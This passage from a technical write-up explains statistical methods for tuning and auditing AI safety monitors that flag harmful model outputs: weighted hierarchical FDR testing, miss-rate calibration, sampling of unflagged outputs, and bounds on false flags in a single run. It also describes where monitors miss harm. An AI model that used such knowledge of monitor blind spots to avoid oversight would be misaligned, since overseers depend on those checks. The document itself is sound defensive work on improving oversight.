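Weights give some hypotheses looser thresholds and others stricter ones. If the weights in a family of 100 average 1, the smallest value of p × 100/weight is a valid p-value for the parent under any dependence. With a weight of 10 for nerve agents, the p-value for weapons falls from 0.1 to 0.01, just low enough to pass. TreeBH must then use the same weights to test the subcategories, or it will flag weapons but not nerve agents. Bogomolov and colleagues allow a different test inside a family, but their proof then needs the stronger independence condition described earlier.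 Because the weights must average 1, only a few subcategories can have large ones, and giving ten of them a weight of 10 would leave the other 90 with a weight of 0.

*A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2017) adds weights to the p-filter and lets a designer leave chosen leaves out of the category layer. A nerve agents leaf could then be flagged even if its parent category, weapons, is not. Leaving a leaf out does not loosen its own threshold, so this helps only when the batch contains other harms.

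Ramdas and colleagues also allow penalty weights, which make flags on important hypotheses count for more in the FDR. The weighted rate can be misleading. If the only two flags are a correct one on nerve agents with weight 10 and a wrong one on insults with weight 1, the weighted FDP is 1/11, or about 9%, although half the flags are wrong.

Smaller families help only if they reduce the total correction applied between a harm and the top level. Splitting the 100 kinds of weapons harm into ten groups of ten gives the group containing nerve agents a Simes value of 0.01, but combining the ten groups multiplies that by ten, so the value for weapons returns to 0.1. Moving nerve agents into a new top-level category with four other severe harms works better, because the new category's Simes value is 0.005, below the limit of 0.10/11, or about 0.009.

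A separate budget is easier to explain to a safety team. The team could run BH at 2% on ten severe harms and TreeBH at 8% on the rest, and each part would keep its own guarantee. If the team used flat BH for both parts, the combined list would have an FDR of at most 10%, the sum of the two targets. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) also supports separate analyses. It shows that, under a Bayesian definition of the false discovery rate, controlling the rate at the same level in every class of hypotheses also controls it at that level in the combined list. Its main argument for combining classes is that more cases improve the estimates.

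Testing single outputs directly can produce many false flags when the harm is rare. If one output in 100,000 contains instructions for nerve agents, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 wrong flags per million outputs and at most about ten correct ones. A team might be willing to read 1,000 outputs to catch ten such answers, but not to catch ten insults. It should keep these flags in a separate queue, because adding them to a queue of 1,000 flags with 100 mistakes would raise the share of wrong flags from 10% to about 55%.

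### Setting a limit on misses

All these designs depend on the classifier giving the severe harm a small p-value in the first place. A developer that wants to limit misses directly can choose the threshold using harmful examples. Schirmer and colleagues do this with the same kind of calibration they use for false alarms. They score n harmful conversations and choose the threshold that raises the fewest alarms while keeping

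(number missed + 1)/(n + 1)

at or below the permitted miss rate. With 99 harmful conversations and a 10% limit, the monitor may miss nine of them. With a 1% limit it may miss none, so the harmful conversation that looks safest sets the threshold for everything. As with false alarms, the limit holds on average over calibration sets, and a stricter version is available.

Schirmer and colleagues tested miss-rate control only on maths answers, where a miss meant failing to flag a wrong solution. The miss rate stayed within its limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms. For a rare harm, false alarms could far outnumber correct flags. If 1,000 of a million outputs were harmful, and catching 95% of them required a 5% false alarm rate, there would be 950 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones. A strict limit on misses and a strict FDR limit can both hold only if the classifier separates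 harmful outputs from harmless ones very well.

The guarantee also covers only harm that resembles the calibration examples. If those examples come from past flags, they leave out the harms the monitor missed, and the estimated miss rate will be too low. Benchmarks can also make the miss rate look too low if their examples are too easy to catch. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that seven monitors caught a smaller share of harmful requests when the model answered them than when it refused them, and that combining monitors helped little.

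### Checking what the monitor did not flag

A team can estimate misses in live traffic by labelling a random sample of unflagged outputs. If 0.1% of all unflagged outputs were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful ones only about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the harmful share of unflagged outputs. For a sample of n with no harmful outputs, the bound is roughly 3/n.

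That bound may be too loose for a rare harm. In the first example of a million outputs, the monitor left 989,110 unflagged, so a bound of 0.1% allows for about 990 missed harms. The monitor caught 900, so its recall could be as low as 48%, although it was actually 90%. Showing that fewer than 0.01% of the unflagged outputs are harmful would take about 30,000 labels, and would fail if the sample included even one harmful output.

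At OpenAI's estimated harassment rate, an audit of 3,000 outputs is too small to reliably detect missed harassment. A monitor that flagged nothing would pass 77% of the time, because a sample that size usually contains no harassment.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of reviewers' time. If a team labels 3,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and finds 24 harmful ones, it can estimate that the monitor missed about 80 in that group. The team still needs a random sample of the remaining outputs, which might reveal harms the classifier does not recognise. Random audits also supply better examples than past flags for calibrating a miss limit, because the monitor did not select those examples for their high scores.

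### Bounds on the errors in a single run

FDR control limits the average FDP across runs, so the FDP in a particular run can be higher. Some methods instead give an upper bound on that run's FDP, which holds with a chosen probability such as 90%. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes how closed testing can give such a bound for every possible set of flags at once. The bound therefore still holds if the team chooses its flags after seeing the results, for instance by keeping only those from one customer.

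The method tests every combination of outputs to see whether all the outputs in it could be harmless, and rules out a combination if its Simes value is at most 0.10. If the Simes test is valid for the harmless outputs, there is at least a 90% chance that the true set of harmless outputs is not ruled out. In that case, the number of mistakes in any selection is at most the largest number of outputs the selection shares with any one remaining combination.

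The five outputs used to introduce BH had p-values of 0.004, 0.045, 0.052, 0.090 and 0.600. Every combination that includes the first output has a Simes value of at most 0.004 × 5 = 0.02, so the method rules out all of these combinations. The other four outputs together have a Simes value of 0.104, so that combination is not ruled out.

| Outputs selected, by p-value | Most that could be wrong |
|---|---|
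| 0.004 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.004 and 0.045 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.004, 0.045 and 0.052 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.045 and 0.052 | 2 of 2 |

BH at 10% flagged the first three outputs. It guarantees an average FDP of at most 10%, but the 90% bound for this run is 67%.

Closed testing also gives a minimum number of harmful outputs in any set, including the set a monitor leaves unflagged. It can therefore show that a monitor has missed harms, but not that it has caught them all.

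Large batches need shortcuts because there are too many combinations to check. *Fast confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion over a path* (2025) develops one for a list that grows one hypothesis at a time. Another approach starts by bounding the number of false positives in each of a few reference sets. *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019) recommends reference sets that resemble the selections a user expects to make, and *Post hoc false positive control for spatially structured hypotheses* (2018) arranges them in trees. For a harm monitor, the reference sets could be the harm categories. If at most three outputs in the weapons set and at most ten in the harassment set are harmless, a selection of ten outputs from the first and 20 from the second contains at most 13 false flags.

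In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) derive bounds for conformal p-values that hold at every threshold at once, but not for every possible set of outputs. If the calibration and new outputs are exchangeable, the p-values of harmless outputs follow a known joint distribution, whichever classifier is used. They simulate this distribution many times and draw a curve that, in 90% of simulations, stays above the number of small p-values at every threshold. Dividing the curve's height by the number of flags gives the bound. If the curve allows 15 wrong flags at a threshold where the monitor raises 60, the bound on the share of wrong flags is 25%.

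On a set of drug and protein pairs, the bound stayed above the true FDP at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. Song and colleagues also simulated an analyst who kept raising the BH target until the procedure selected at least 5% of cases. The final target understated the true FDP, but their bound did not. Because the bound has to cover every threshold, it can be loose at the one a team uses.

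E-values allow the level to be chosen after seeing the data, but their guarantee holds only on average. *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026) calculates the lowest level at which an improved form of e-BH can flag a given number of hypotheses. With e-values of 10, 10 and 1, flagging one hypothesis requires a level of 18%, while flagging two requires 14%. Neither percentage limits the share of flags that are false in that particular run.

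A safety team should prefer a bound on the realised FDP when a major decision, such as whether to withdraw a model, depends on a single batch, or when investigators want to see the flags before choosing which to pursue. It should set the confidence level high, because a 90% bound can be completely wrong in the other 10% of runs. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies of one harmless output, closed testing would wrongly conclude in one run in ten that every copy was harmful. For a routine review queue, where the proportion of false flags averages out over many batches, FDR control will usually let the team act on more flags.
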